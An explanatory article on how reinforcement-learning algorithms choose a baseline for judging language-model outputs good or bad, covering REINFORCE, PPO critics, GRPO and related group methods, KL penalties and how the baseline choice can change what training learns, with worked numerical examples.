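# What baseline decides that a model output counts as good or bad during training

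## How a model's output is counted as good or bad

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To produce a response, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model first learns to predict large amounts of existing text. Developers then usually train it on feedback. The model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

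Whether training raises or lowers a response's probability depends on what the algorithm compares its score with. If a response scores 0.5, an algorithm that compares it with an average of 0.25 would raise its probability, while one that compares it with a pass mark of 0.6 would lower it.

### Policies, responses and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the text that goes into the model is called the prompt, x, and the text that comes out is the response, y. The model being trained is called the policy, π. It is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write this probability as a product with one factor per token, where each factor depends on the prompt and the tokens so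 far.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Over several hundred tokens, such products become tiny, so programs use the logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token response is about −1.71. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer a response's log-probability is to zero, the more likely the response is.

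The reward, R, is the score for a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a method, RLHF, in which the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from an automatic checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Usually one reward covers the whole response, so a good opening sentence and a bad final one get the same reward. Training aims to maximize the expected reward, which is the average over the responses the policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

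### Weight times gradient

Lambert reduces a large family of training algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, to one shape:

change in parameters ∝ weight × ∇ log π(y | x)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and a small number called the learning rate sets the scale. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which small changes to the parameters most quickly raise a quantity, here the log-probability of the response the model just produced. The weight is a single number. A positive weight makes that response more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero leaves the parameters unchanged. The further the weight is from zero, the more the parameters change.

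The simplest weight is the reward itself, and a short calculation shows why it works. The gradient of a logarithm is a relative change: ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. To find the average update for a prompt, multiply each response's update by the probability of sampling it and add up over all responses:

Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ R(x, y) · ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y)

The last sum is the expected reward. Dividing by π compensates for common responses appearing more often in the sample. Each update is a noisy estimate from one or a few responses, but on average the updates move in the direction that increases the expected reward fastest. Ronald Williams published this procedure in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

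The calculation assumes on-policy training, in which the current version of the policy generates the responses. Off-policy training uses responses from an older version or a different model. Lambert notes that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from an earlier version such as the checkpoint where training began.

### Baseline and advantage

Most algorithms subtract a baseline, b, from the reward, R, before using it as a weight. The difference, R − b, is the advantage. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as recentring the signal, so that when the baseline is the expected reward, a positive weight means the response did better than expected and a negative weight means it did worse. Strictly, "advantage" applies only when the baseline is the policy's own expected reward, but here it covers any baseline. People also use "baseline"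 more loosely, for any standard that an algorithm compares an output against.

The idea is older than language models. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Richard Sutton's work of 1984, which added a "reinforcement comparison" term to several learning rules and proposed the average reward as a good value for it. Williams later proved that the subtraction adds no bias, which means that it leaves the average update exactly where it was. The proof takes one line. The baseline contributes b · ∇ log π(y | x) to each update, and on average that comes to

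Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of that sum is zero and the baseline b drops out, however large it is. Pushing every response up equally changes nothing, because one response can gain probability only if another loses it.

The argument does not require b to be constant. Han and Hu allow it to vary with the prompt and even to be random, as long as, for a given prompt, it is independent of the response whose reward it offsets. The cancellation can fail when training is off-policy and the algorithm caps its correction for the mismatch between the policy that generated the responses and the one being trained. The cancellation also holds only on average, so two baselines with the same average update can produce very different individual updates.

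### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The policy gives A probability 0.6, B probability 0.3 and C probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The less likely answers have higher rewards, as is common at the start of training. The expected reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. With 0.25 as the baseline, A has an advantage of −0.25, B has +0.25 and C has +0.75.

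The example needs parameters to show how the probabilities move. The simplest choice comes from the gradient bandit, a textbook algorithm for choosing repeatedly among a few options (*Gradient-Bandit Algorithms*, McGill University lecture slides, 2023). Each answer has one adjustable number, its preference, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that preference. Only the gaps between preferences matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them changes no probability. For this policy, "weight times gradient" means that the preference of the sampled answer changes by weight × (1 − its probability). The preference of every other answer changes by −weight × its own probability, so it always moves in the opposite direction from the sampled answer's preference.

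The table gives the weights under three baselines, together with the result of one average update at a learning rate of 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Weight, baseline 0 | Weight, baseline 0.25 | Weight, baseline 1 | Probability after one average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | 0.341 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | +1 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.114 |

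The three baselines share the final column because their differences cancel on average, as answer A shows. A, B and C are sampled with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With baseline 0, sampling A changes nothing, sampling B lowers A's preference by 0.30, and sampling C lowers it by 0.60, so the average change is −(0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60) = −0.15. With baseline 0.25, sampling A lowers A's preference by 0.10, sampling B lowers it by 0.15, and sampling C lowers it by 0.45, so the average change is −(0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.45) = −0.15 again.

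### The reference model and KL divergence

Rewards are not the only thing an algorithm can use for comparison. Many methods also keep a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, and ask how probable each response was under it. The log ratio

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

is positive if the policy now gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives less.

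Averaging this log ratio over responses from the policy gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Practitioners often call it a distance, though Lambert points out that it does not meet the mathematical definition of one, partly because swapping the two models generally changes the result. In the order above, it becomes large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference model considers unlikely. In the three-answer example, with the starting policy as the reference model, the single update in the table produces a KL divergence of about 0.006. Many training objectives subtract β times the KL divergence from the expected reward to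 penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model.

### Three senses of "good"

With these pieces in place, the statement that training "counts a response as good" could mean any of the following.

- **Good by weight.** The algorithm sampled the response and gave it a positive update weight.
- **Good by movement.** The response's probability rises in the average update, once the effects of sampling all the other responses are included.
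- **Good by reference.** The response is more likely under the policy than it was under the reference model.

In the example with the mean reward as baseline, these senses agree at the first step, where B and C are good in every sense and A in none. They can disagree under other baselines. With baseline 0, B and C receive positive weights and A receives zero, so no update pushes A down directly and a log of the weights would show no negative feedback. A's probability still falls from 0.6 to 0.545, because B and C gain probability and the total must stay at 1. With baseline 1, no answer ever gets a positive weight, yet B and C gain exactly as much on average as they do with baseline 0. B is then bad by weight, since it gets −0.5 each time it appears, but good by movement, since its probability rises on average.

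So the sign of a weight is, by itself, a poor guide to whether a response's probability will rise or fall. Comparing the reward with the policy's own average is a better guide, though not a perfect one. Suppose B's reward were 0.1 instead of 0.5. The mean would then be 0.13, giving B an advantage of −0.03. B's probability would still rise in the average update, from 0.3 to about 0.309, because A loses so much probability that some of it goes to B, even though B is slightly below average.

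Later in training, an output can be good by comparison with the reference model but bad in the other two senses. Repeating the average update eight times, and recomputing the probabilities after each step, brings the policy to roughly 0.22 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.25 for C, at a KL divergence of about 0.31 from its starting point. The expected reward is now about 0.52, just above B's reward of 0.5. With the current mean as the baseline, B gets a slightly negative weight and its probability begins to fall, so it is bad by both weight and movement. But B's probability started at 0.3 and is now 0.52, so B is still good by reference, and will be until C has gained much more probability. If the baseline had been 0 throughout, B would still get a weight of +0.5 each time it was sampled, even as its probability fell.

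In a real language model, responses share parameters, so an update on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Three lines of arithmetic are therefore not enough to calculate how a particular response's probability will change. The cancellation proof still holds because it relies only on the probabilities summing to one. The distinction between the three senses also still matters, because training methods differ in which of them they control.

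Training algorithms judge outputs against different standards, some of which stay fixed throughout training while others change with the policy. Some algorithms compare a response's reward with the expected reward, which they estimate from a running average, from a second network trained to predict it, or from other responses to the same prompt. Others use a fixed pass mark or the response's rank among other responses. A KL penalty compares the policy's probabilities with those of a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses a reference point taken from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. In *KL for a KL* (2026), the reward for each token is a teacher model's log-probability minus the policy's own, and the same one-line proof shows that a baseline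 cancels there too.

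## Comparing an output with the expected reward

In the three-answer example, the expected reward of 0.25 was a sum over every answer the policy could give. A language model can produce too many responses for that, so training algorithms estimate the expected reward. Any error in the estimate shifts the update weight. If the estimate is too high, a response that scores above the policy's true average can still get a negative weight.

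### One average for all prompts

Williams's REINFORCE allows any constant as the baseline, and a cheap choice is a running average of past rewards. After each response, the algorithm moves the average a small step η towards the newest reward:

b ← b + η · (R − b)

With η = 0.1, a reward of 1 raises an average of 0.25 to 0.325. But the same average is used for easy and hard prompts. Suppose a run of easy prompts has raised it to 0.6 just before the policy gives answer B, which scores 0.5. B gets a weight of −0.1, even though it scores 0.25 above the policy's average on that prompt. Such errors cancel on average, but they make individual updates noisier. Some current methods, such as REINFORCE++, use the average of the current batch. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this baseline also ignores differences in difficulty, because a batch mixes many prompts.

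ReMax generates one extra response to each prompt greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and uses that response's reward as the baseline for the prompt. In the three-answer example, the greedy answer is A, so the baseline is 0 and B gets +0.5.

### PPO's critic

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic is usually a copy of a language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of token probabilities. It takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far (the state s_t) and predicts the reward that the finished response will get, V(s_t). Training reduces the squared error between V(s_t) and the actual reward. Before the first token, V estimates the expected reward for the prompt, and this estimate changes as tokens are added.

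These changes let PPO give different tokens different signs. For each token, take the change in the forecast, δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). For the last token, the actual reward replaces the next forecast, so δ_t = R − V(s_t). Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from the current token onwards and shrinks the later ones by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

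Suppose a three-token answer is wrong and scores 0. The critic predicted a reward of 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first token and 0.3 after the second.

| Token | Change in forecast, δ | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.025 | −0.5 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.8 |
| Third | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With λ = 0, the first token gets a positive weight because the critic's forecast improved after it. With λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and each token's weight is the final reward minus the forecast just before that token. Every token in this wrong answer then gets a negative weight. The first token's weight changes sign at a λ of about 0.47.

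The value of λ also determines how much the critic's errors can harm training. At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline. Its forecast depends only on the text before the token, so its errors add noise but don't change the average update. At lower values, later forecasts replace part of the reward, so their errors do change the average update, though the updates are usually less noisy.

A fixed λ below 1 works badly for long responses. At λ = 0.95, the actual reward has almost no influence on a token a thousand places from the end. Several recent systems therefore set λ = 1 − 1/(αT) for a response of T tokens. With α = 1.5, the actual reward still has about half the weight at the first token of a long response, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

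Shen and colleagues used this setting with rewards of −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a right one. Long failed responses all scored −1, but their average token weight depended on the prompt. It was close to zero on hard prompts, because the critic had predicted failure. It was below −1 on easy prompts, where the critic had predicted success, so an unexpected failure counted for much more than an expected one.

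### Averages over a group of responses

A critic is expensive. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it needs 112 gigabytes of additional memory during training, according to Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) in *VinePPO*. Group methods do without one. The policy answers the same prompt G times, and the average reward of those answers becomes the baseline. For response i, the leave-one-out method (RLOO) averages the other G − 1 rewards:

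b_i = (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and its variant Dr. GRPO average all G rewards, including that of response i:

R̄ = (1 / G) · Σ_j R_j

GRPO also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which changes its size but not its sign. The baseline adjusts to the prompt's difficulty because all the responses answer the same prompt, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. But every token in a response gets the same weight.

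Including a response's own reward in its baseline breaks the rule that the two must be independent. In this case the breach is harmless. The G rewards add up to R_i + (G − 1) · b_i, so

R_i − R̄ = R_i − [R_i + (G − 1) · b_i] / G = ((G − 1) / G) · (R_i − b_i)

The leave-one-out and group-mean advantages therefore always have the same sign. The group-mean advantage equals the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by a factor that is the same for every response in the group, 3/4 in a group of four and 7/8 in a group of eight. Han and Hu conclude that Dr. GRPO and RLOO are practically equivalent, since adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this factor. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models on multi-turn conversations, likewise derives a correction to the GRPO gradient that shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size.

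*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the leave-one-out advantage of response i as the average of R_i − R_j over the other responses j. A response's weight is therefore its average margin over the rest of the group, so a judge that can only compare two responses at a time can compute it.

### Luck in small groups

The mean reward of a few responses is a rough estimate of the expected reward. Suppose the policy from the three-answer example answers four times and gives A, A, B and C. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, their mean is 0.375, and B gets +0.125. If the same policy had instead given B, B, C and C, the mean would have been 0.75 and each B would have got −0.25. Training would therefore make B more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, though the policy is the same. With the true expected reward as the baseline,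 B would get +0.25 both times.

The second group is unlikely. When B appears in a group of four from this policy, its weight is positive 81% of the time, zero 13.5% of the time and negative 5.5% of the time. The chance of a negative weight is 10% in a group of two and about 1.8% in a group of eight. B's leave-one-out advantage averages exactly +0.25 over all possible groups, so the wrong signs slow learning without sending it in the wrong direction.

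This kind of sign error can occur only with at least three levels of reward. If a checker gives only 0 or 1, the group mean lies between them, so a right answer never gets a negative weight and a wrong answer never gets a positive one. Luck can still change the size of the weight or reduce it to zero. With graded rewards, a poor answer can get a positive weight because the rest of its group was worse.

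*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses errors in the size of the advantage. It assumes rewards of 0 or 1 and considers only mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong answer, because no other group produces an update. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, a mixed group of eight answers still has at least one success, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. With exactly one success, the right answer gets +0.875 instead of the +0.95 it would get if the baseline were the true success rate, and each wrong answer gets −0.125 instead of −0.05, a penalty 2.5 times as large as it should be. On easy prompts, right answers get too much credit and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

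Yang and colleagues consider groups of two to eight outputs and assume that every success rate is equally likely. They prove that the advantage is too low more than 63% of the time on prompts with a success rate below 50%, and more than 78% of the time on prompts with a success rate below 25%. Below 12.5%, it is always too low.

The bias appears only when some groups are set aside. Over all groups, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, as Yang and colleagues state. The groups they set aside would have contributed zero, so leaving them out does not change the total update. Leaving them out does matter if the algorithm replaces them with new mixed groups, because that changes how much each prompt counts. Yang and colleagues propose to correct the weights with a running record of difficulty, and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. Their correction also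 puts more weight on hard prompts, which could improve the results for reasons unrelated to the bias.

### Groups with no signal

If all the responses in a group pass, or all fail, each reward equals the mean and every weight is zero, so the group's rewards do not change the policy. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, this happens in a group of G responses with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. In groups of eight, that is less than 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 43% at a success rate of 90% and 92% at a success rate of 1%.

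One remedy, used by the GRPO variant DAPO, is to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draw new ones until the batch contains only mixed groups. Shen and colleagues found that this also improved their own system, compared with keeping every group. But generating the discarded responses still uses compute, so other methods try to reduce this waste in advance. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) filters out unpromising prompts before the policy answers them. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) divides a fixed number of responses unevenly across prompts. At a success rate of 1%, for example, raising the group size from 8 to 64 lowers the chance of an all-wrong group from 92% to 53%.

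Shen and colleagues estimate a prompt's success rate, p̂, from their critic's forecast and the prompt's past results. They accept the prompt with a probability that rises with 4p̂(1 − p̂), which peaks when p̂ is one half, and they set a small minimum probability so that every prompt can still be chosen. This reduced the number of discarded responses and improved scores.

None of these methods helps if the policy never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on finding a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one, and training it with Dr. GRPO didn't help. Neither did three methods that add step-by-step credit or encourage varied answers. When half of the training data consisted of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned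 to solve the original task with Dr. GRPO.

The kind of easy task mattered. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to try only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because a simple lookup solves them. The experiments cover one small model and one artificial task, but the basic obstacle is general. When several responses fail with the same reward, subtracting a different baseline cannot show which one came closest to succeeding.

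### Tracking each prompt over time

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace the group with a record for each prompt. The policy answers once, and the baseline is an estimate of its success rate from earlier visits to the same prompt. The record consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of successes and failures. The baseline is v = α / (α + β), and after a reward r of 0 or 1 the algorithm updates both counts:

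α ← ρ · α + r

β ← ρ · β + (1 − r)

The factor ρ discounts old results, and it gets smaller the further the policy has moved, in KL divergence, since it last answered the prompt. If α is 2 and β is 6, the baseline is 0.25 and a right answer has an advantage of +0.75. With ρ = 0.9, that answer raises the baseline to about 0.34 for the next visit to the prompt. The algorithm computes the advantage before this update, which keeps the baseline independent of the current response. It then subtracts the batch's average advantage, which can flip the sign of an advantage close to zero, and divides by the batch's standard deviation.

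Xu and Ding's method can get a training signal from a single failed response, without waiting for the slowest response in a group to finish. In tests with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five hard mathematics benchmarks.

A simpler tracker, which used the mean of the last eight rewards for each prompt as its baseline, did much worse in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model scored 80.4% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before reinforcement learning and 79.8% after training with this tracker. It scored 97.3% after training with a critic and 93.5% with a stabilized version of GRPO. A second experiment trained a model to write in a particular style and changed the rewarded style during training. A baseline made from the last 128 rewards lagged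 after each change because it still contained rewards for the old style, while the critic adapted quickly.

These results do not contradict Xu and Ding's, because their tracker discounts old rewards faster when the policy changes and starts from a set of trial responses to each prompt. Without these features, past rewards seem to predict current rewards poorly when the policy is changing fast.

### A quantile instead of the mean

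A few very good responses can raise a group's mean enough to give decent responses negative weights, as happened to B in the group B, B, C, C. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, replace the mean with the K-quantile, the lowest reward r for which at least a share K of the group scored r or less. For pass/fail rewards, this works like a switch:

baseline = 0 if the group's success rate is at most 1 − K, and 1 otherwise

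With K = 0.4 and a group of eight responses, the baseline is 0 if three pass, so those three get positive weights and the five failures get zero. If six pass, the baseline is 1, so those six get zero and the two failures get negative weights. Training therefore reinforces successes on hard prompts and suppresses failures on easy ones. With a well-chosen K, about 80% of responses had a weight of zero.

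Wu and colleagues wanted to control entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. In training with DAPO, they found that responses with negative weights caused most of an early surge in entropy, after which performance stalled. Their quantile baseline kept entropy steadier and raised the accuracy of single attempts on competition mathematics. However, a response's own reward can move the quantile, and unlike with the group mean, the effect is not a fixed factor that the learning rate could absorb.

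The table shows the weight B gets in the two groups from the luck example under each estimate, before any division by a standard deviation.

| Baseline | B in A, A, B, C | B in B, B, C, C |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward, 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Greedy answer's reward, 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Leave-one-out mean | +0.167 | −0.333 |
| Group mean | +0.125 | −0.25 |
| Quantile, K = 0.4 | +0.5 | 0 |

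Such differences do not always matter much after thousands of updates. In *BNPO*, Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model using four critic-free methods: REINFORCE with a group mean, ReMax, GRPO and REINFORCE++. The average score on four tests rose from 16.1 to between 38.1 and 38.9, depending on the method. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 22.5 to between 46.8 and 47.6.

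### How accurate critics are

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues found good reason to doubt the critic's estimates in PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, had the policy finish each partial solution 256 times, and took the share of correct answers as the true value. Early in training, few of the critic's estimates fell within 0.05 of that value, and the proportion that did rose only to about 65%. When they generated five possible next steps from the same point, the critic rated the best one highest only slightly more often than chance for most of training.

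The same kind of critic appeared to work well by a standard measure, since its forecasts explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. A critic may reach such figures by telling easy prompts from hard ones, even if it cannot tell a good step from a bad one on the same prompt, which it must do to give tokens the right signs.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaced the critic with sampling. At each step of a solution, the policy generated nine continuations, and their average reward served as the estimate of expected reward. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were accurate. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time.

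Critics have since improved, partly through better preparation. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes how a critic without prior training starts out uncalibrated, so its errors distort the early GAE weights. Hou and colleagues train their critic on a large body of responses beforehand, then update it twice for every policy update. With only one critic update per policy update, the AIME 2025 score fell from 97.3% to 95.0%. Shen and colleagues prepare their critic on responses from both weak and strong policies, because the initial policy alone produces too few long, correct answers to learn from.

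Other work changes what the critic does or what information it receives. *TPPO* (2026) trains the critic to model how the forecast changes from token to token. This made it more accurate than PPO's critic at every position, although its error still grew towards the end of a response. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the critic writes out its reasoning before giving a number, and it ranks possible next steps more reliably. In *Le Critique* (2026), critics given useful information hidden from the policy outperformed the mean baseline after only 20 steps of preparation. Such information, for example a reference solution, introduces no bias of its own as long as it is independent of the policy's next token, given the text so far.

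Shen and colleagues tested their critic against a modern version of GRPO on models of up to 397 billion parameters. On a 35-billion-parameter model, the average score was 80.5 with the critic and 76.4 without it, though the critic was also used to choose the prompts. On the largest model, where the critic was not used to choose prompts, the score was still higher with it, at 87.3 compared with 85.1.

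Whether a critic is worth its cost also depends on the batch size, the number of responses per update. Larger batches average out noise but leave bias untouched. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update follows the true gradient, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, by

c / √(1 + ν / B)

Here B is the batch size, ν measures noise, and c is the best alignment the method can reach with unlimited data. For example, suppose a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while the group mean has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses per update, alignment is 0.57 for the critic and 0.30 for the group mean. The two are equal at 1,500 responses, and at 4,000 the group mean is higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.79.

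The pattern largely held in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better at small batch sizes. In mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO outperformed PPO from about 1,000 responses per update when PPO relied heavily on its critic's forecasts. When PPO relied on them lightly, GRPO only matched it. On long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO did not match PPO until about 2,000 responses per update, although Wei and colleagues ran that comparison only once per method. In some simulated robot-control tasks, PPO still did better at a batch size of 65,536.

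### What developers use

PPO was the standard choice for early training on human feedback, including for ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues report that most open-source developers abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO in 2025. Shen and colleagues cite 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi, Xiaomi and the Intern-S2 team as examples of critic-free training. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, is an exception. Its developers trained it on agentic tasks using Hou and colleagues' method, with a critic and one response per prompt. Some attempts at these tasks take far longer than others, so training on a group of responses would mean waiting for the slowest.

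## When the choice of baseline changes what is learned

The common summary of the cancellation proof, that a baseline only reduces noise, is true under three conditions. Training must take steps so small that only the average update matters. The responses must come from the current policy or be corrected exactly for the difference. The scale of the weights must not depend on which responses the policy happened to produce. If any of these conditions fails, the baseline can change which policy training ends with.

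### Large steps on a few samples

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.7, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy draws one answer, and the algorithm makes one gradient-bandit update with a learning rate of 1. The table shows the probability of the better answer after the update.

| Baseline | Better answer's probability after drawing it | Better answer's probability after drawing the other | Average gain in its preference over the other's |
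|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.332 | +0.15 |
| 0.85 | 0.537 | 0.537 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.786 | +0.15 |

The averages in the last column are the same for all three baselines, as the proof requires. But the policy draws a single answer. A baseline of 0 makes whichever answer it draws more likely, and a baseline of 2 makes that answer less likely. With a baseline of 0.85, the better answer becomes more likely whichever answer the policy draws.

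If the steps were tiny, the policy would draw both answers many times before its probabilities moved much, and these differences would cancel. With large steps, the first draw affects the next ones. The chance that the first three draws all give the worse answer is 25% with baseline 0, 10% with baseline 0.85 and 0.4% with baseline 2.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call the effect of a low baseline committal behaviour and that of a high baseline non-committal behaviour. To separate these effects from noise, they compared baselines at equal distances above and below the minimum-variance one. Both produce updates with the same variance, because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline.

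Their test had three answers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on the worst answer and 0.6% on the best. They trained it by natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the drawn answer:

change in the drawn answer's preference = learning rate × (R − b) / π(y | x)

With a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance one, the policies quickly put almost all their probability on one answer, and in some of the 15 runs that was the second-best answer, worth 0.7. With a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance one, all 15 runs ended at the best answer. The minimum-variance baseline also led some runs to the wrong answer, because it can lie below 0.7, and drawing the second-best answer then makes that answer more likely.

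Chung and colleagues proved that, on this problem, natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of settling permanently on a suboptimal answer. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best answer with probability 1, even though its updates are noisier. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a method.

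A policy can miss an answer forever even if that answer always has some probability, provided the probability falls fast enough. Suppose the chance of drawing the better answer starts at 1/2 and halves after every miss. The probability of never drawing it is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, which is about 0.29. If the chance falls only as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which shrinks to zero, so the policy eventually draws the better answer. In a simpler test with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, Chung and colleagues found that the share of 100 runs that got stuck on the answer with reward 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the learning rate increased.

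High baselines have a drawback too. Chung and colleagues also trained an agent to cross a grid of four rooms, with the most valuable goal in the furthest room. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance one, the agent ended up reaching no goal. Agents trained with higher baselines earned more reward, but their policies stayed too random to settle fully on the best route.

### Why the expected reward works

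In the three-answer test, using the expected reward as the baseline also led every run to the best answer, though some runs took a long time. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proving that natural policy gradient with the exact expected reward as its baseline reaches the best answer with probability 1 from any starting policy. They also prove that the shortfall in reward after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With positive rewards and no baseline, the same algorithm has a positive probability of failing to reach the best answer.

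Lower noise cannot account for the difference. The average squared size of a natural-gradient step is

Σ (R(y) − b)² / π(y | x)

and this grows without limit as the policy becomes certain of one answer, with or without the baseline. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.7, when the better answer has a probability of 0.01, the sum is about 100 with baseline 0 and 9 with the expected reward. At a probability of 0.0001, it is about 10,000 and 900.

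The baseline makes the updates less aggressive. As the policy concentrates on one answer, the expected reward approaches that answer's reward, so the answer's weight shrinks towards zero. Drawing it repeatedly raises its preference only logarithmically, and the chance of drawing something else falls no faster than about 1/t, which is slow enough for a better answer to turn up. Once the better answer gains probability, the expected reward rises above the inferior answer's reward, and the inferior answer begins to lose probability.

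This can take a very long time. Mei and colleagues simulated 20 answers with noisy rewards, where the best answer had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best 0.95. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best answer and took about 8 million updates to shift away from it. The proof also assumes that the algorithm has access to the exact expected reward, which no language-model trainer has.

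A recent experiment fits this explanation. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained bidding policies in a simulated auction where bids below a threshold win nothing. In one set-up with a fixed learning rate, the reward dropped repeatedly without a baseline and much less with one. When they instead capped the size of each update, policies did well with or without a baseline. This would be expected if a baseline works by limiting aggressive updates, because the cap already limits them, but they ran only three seeds per condition.

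How far this applies to language models is uncertain. Trainers generally use ordinary gradients, and Chung and colleagues prove that in the two-answer case these eventually reach the best answer, though the policy can stay near the wrong one for a while. Wu and colleagues found that negatively weighted responses caused an early surge in entropy, which looks like non-committal behaviour in a large model.

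The minimum-variance baseline usually lay below the expected reward in the bandit tests. But Han and Hu expect it to lie above the mean reward in language-model training, because longer responses have larger gradients and tend to earn higher rewards.

Chung and colleagues also suggest drawing answers from a separate policy that keeps every answer likely enough, and correcting exactly for the difference between the two policies. Natural policy gradient then reaches the best answer with any bounded baseline. Without the exact correction, sampling from another policy makes the baseline matter more.

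### Responses from another policy

If a different policy μ generates the responses, the baseline no longer cancels. It subtracts this from the average update:

b · Σ μ(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The sum is the update that would train π to imitate μ. It is zero when the two policies are equal, but generally not otherwise. Subtracting a positive baseline therefore pushes π away from μ, and subtracting a negative one pulls π towards μ.

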